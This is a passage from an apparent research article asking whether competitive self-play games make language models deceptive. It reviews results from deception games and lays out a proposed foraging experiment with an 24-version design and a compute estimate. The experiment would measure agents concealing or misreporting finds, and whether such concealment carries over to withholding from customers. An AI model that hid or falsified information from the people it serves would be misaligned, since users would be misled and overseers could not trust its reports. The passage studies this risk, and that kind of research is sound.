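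Neither project measured honesty. Web of Lies, one of the 13 tests, is a logic puzzle despite its name. The model trained on all three *SPIRAL* games raised its win rate in an unfamiliar game called Truth and Deception from 49.6% to 84.0%, but much of the increase probably reflects learning to play at all rather than growing deceptiveness, because an ordinary instruction-tuned model with no game training already won 75.5% of the time. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) lists trustworthiness among the open problems of self-play.

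Competition can also help safety directly, as it does between the monitor and the agent. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, in which one model learned by attacking and defending itself. A developer who wants the gains in reasoning could also favour games like noughts and crosses, where both players see everything and so have no hidden information to conceal. It is unknown whether such games alone would bring the same gains.

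### An experiment to separate the causes

Most of the comparisons in earlier sections changed several features at once. *The Energy Society* came closer to separating them by removing discussion, removing memory and cutting the number of jobs in separate runs, but it measured efficiency rather than concealment. A direct test would train copies of one model in a simple foraging game and vary competition, shared resources, observability and repetition independently.

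| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
| Payoffs | Own food minus the partner's; own food only; the pair's average |
| Scarcity | Each patch feeds one agent; each patch feeds both |
| Visibility | Agents see only their own region; agents also see what every region held once the round is over |
| Repetition | A new anonymous partner each round; the same partner throughout, with a record |

Every game would have a 90% chance of continuing after each round, and agents could always stay silent. Combining the settings in every possible way gives 24 versions. Four training runs of each would make 96 runs, with 48 on each side of every comparison between two levels of scarcity, visibility or repetition. Changing one feature at a time from a single baseline would need six versions, but the same 96 runs would then put only 16 on each side. If each run took about 25 hours on eight processors, as Liu and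 colleagues' runs with Qwen3-4B did, the experiment would need about 19,000 processor-hours.

Training agents under every combination of these features also tests how the features interact. A patch with room for both agents should make little difference when an agent's reward is its own food minus its partner's, because helping the partner lowers that reward even if the patch is unlimited. Letting the partner see the true state afterwards should deter false reports mainly when the two agents meet again. If it deterred them equally well between agents that never meet again, the explanation based on lost trust would be wrong.

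The researchers would count the useful finds that each agent reported, misreported or kept to itself. They would also measure how well its partner did with the messages blocked, since a false message does no harm if the partner doesn't believe it. Some copies of the agents would forage alone for the same number of training updates, to show the effect of further training when there is no one to hide things from.

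All copies would take tests unrelated to foraging, such as the customer-service cases and the AI-LieDar conversations, before and after training. The scoring would separate truthful answers, silence and falsehoods, and include the cases in which refusal is correct. Each trained copy should count as one observation, however many conversations it has, because conversations with one copy don't show how another training run would have turned out. If zero-sum copies hid more food than the solitary ones but treated customers no differently, the added concealment would have been limited to the game. If they also withheld more from customers, the payoffs of a foraging game would have changed how the model behaves towards people.
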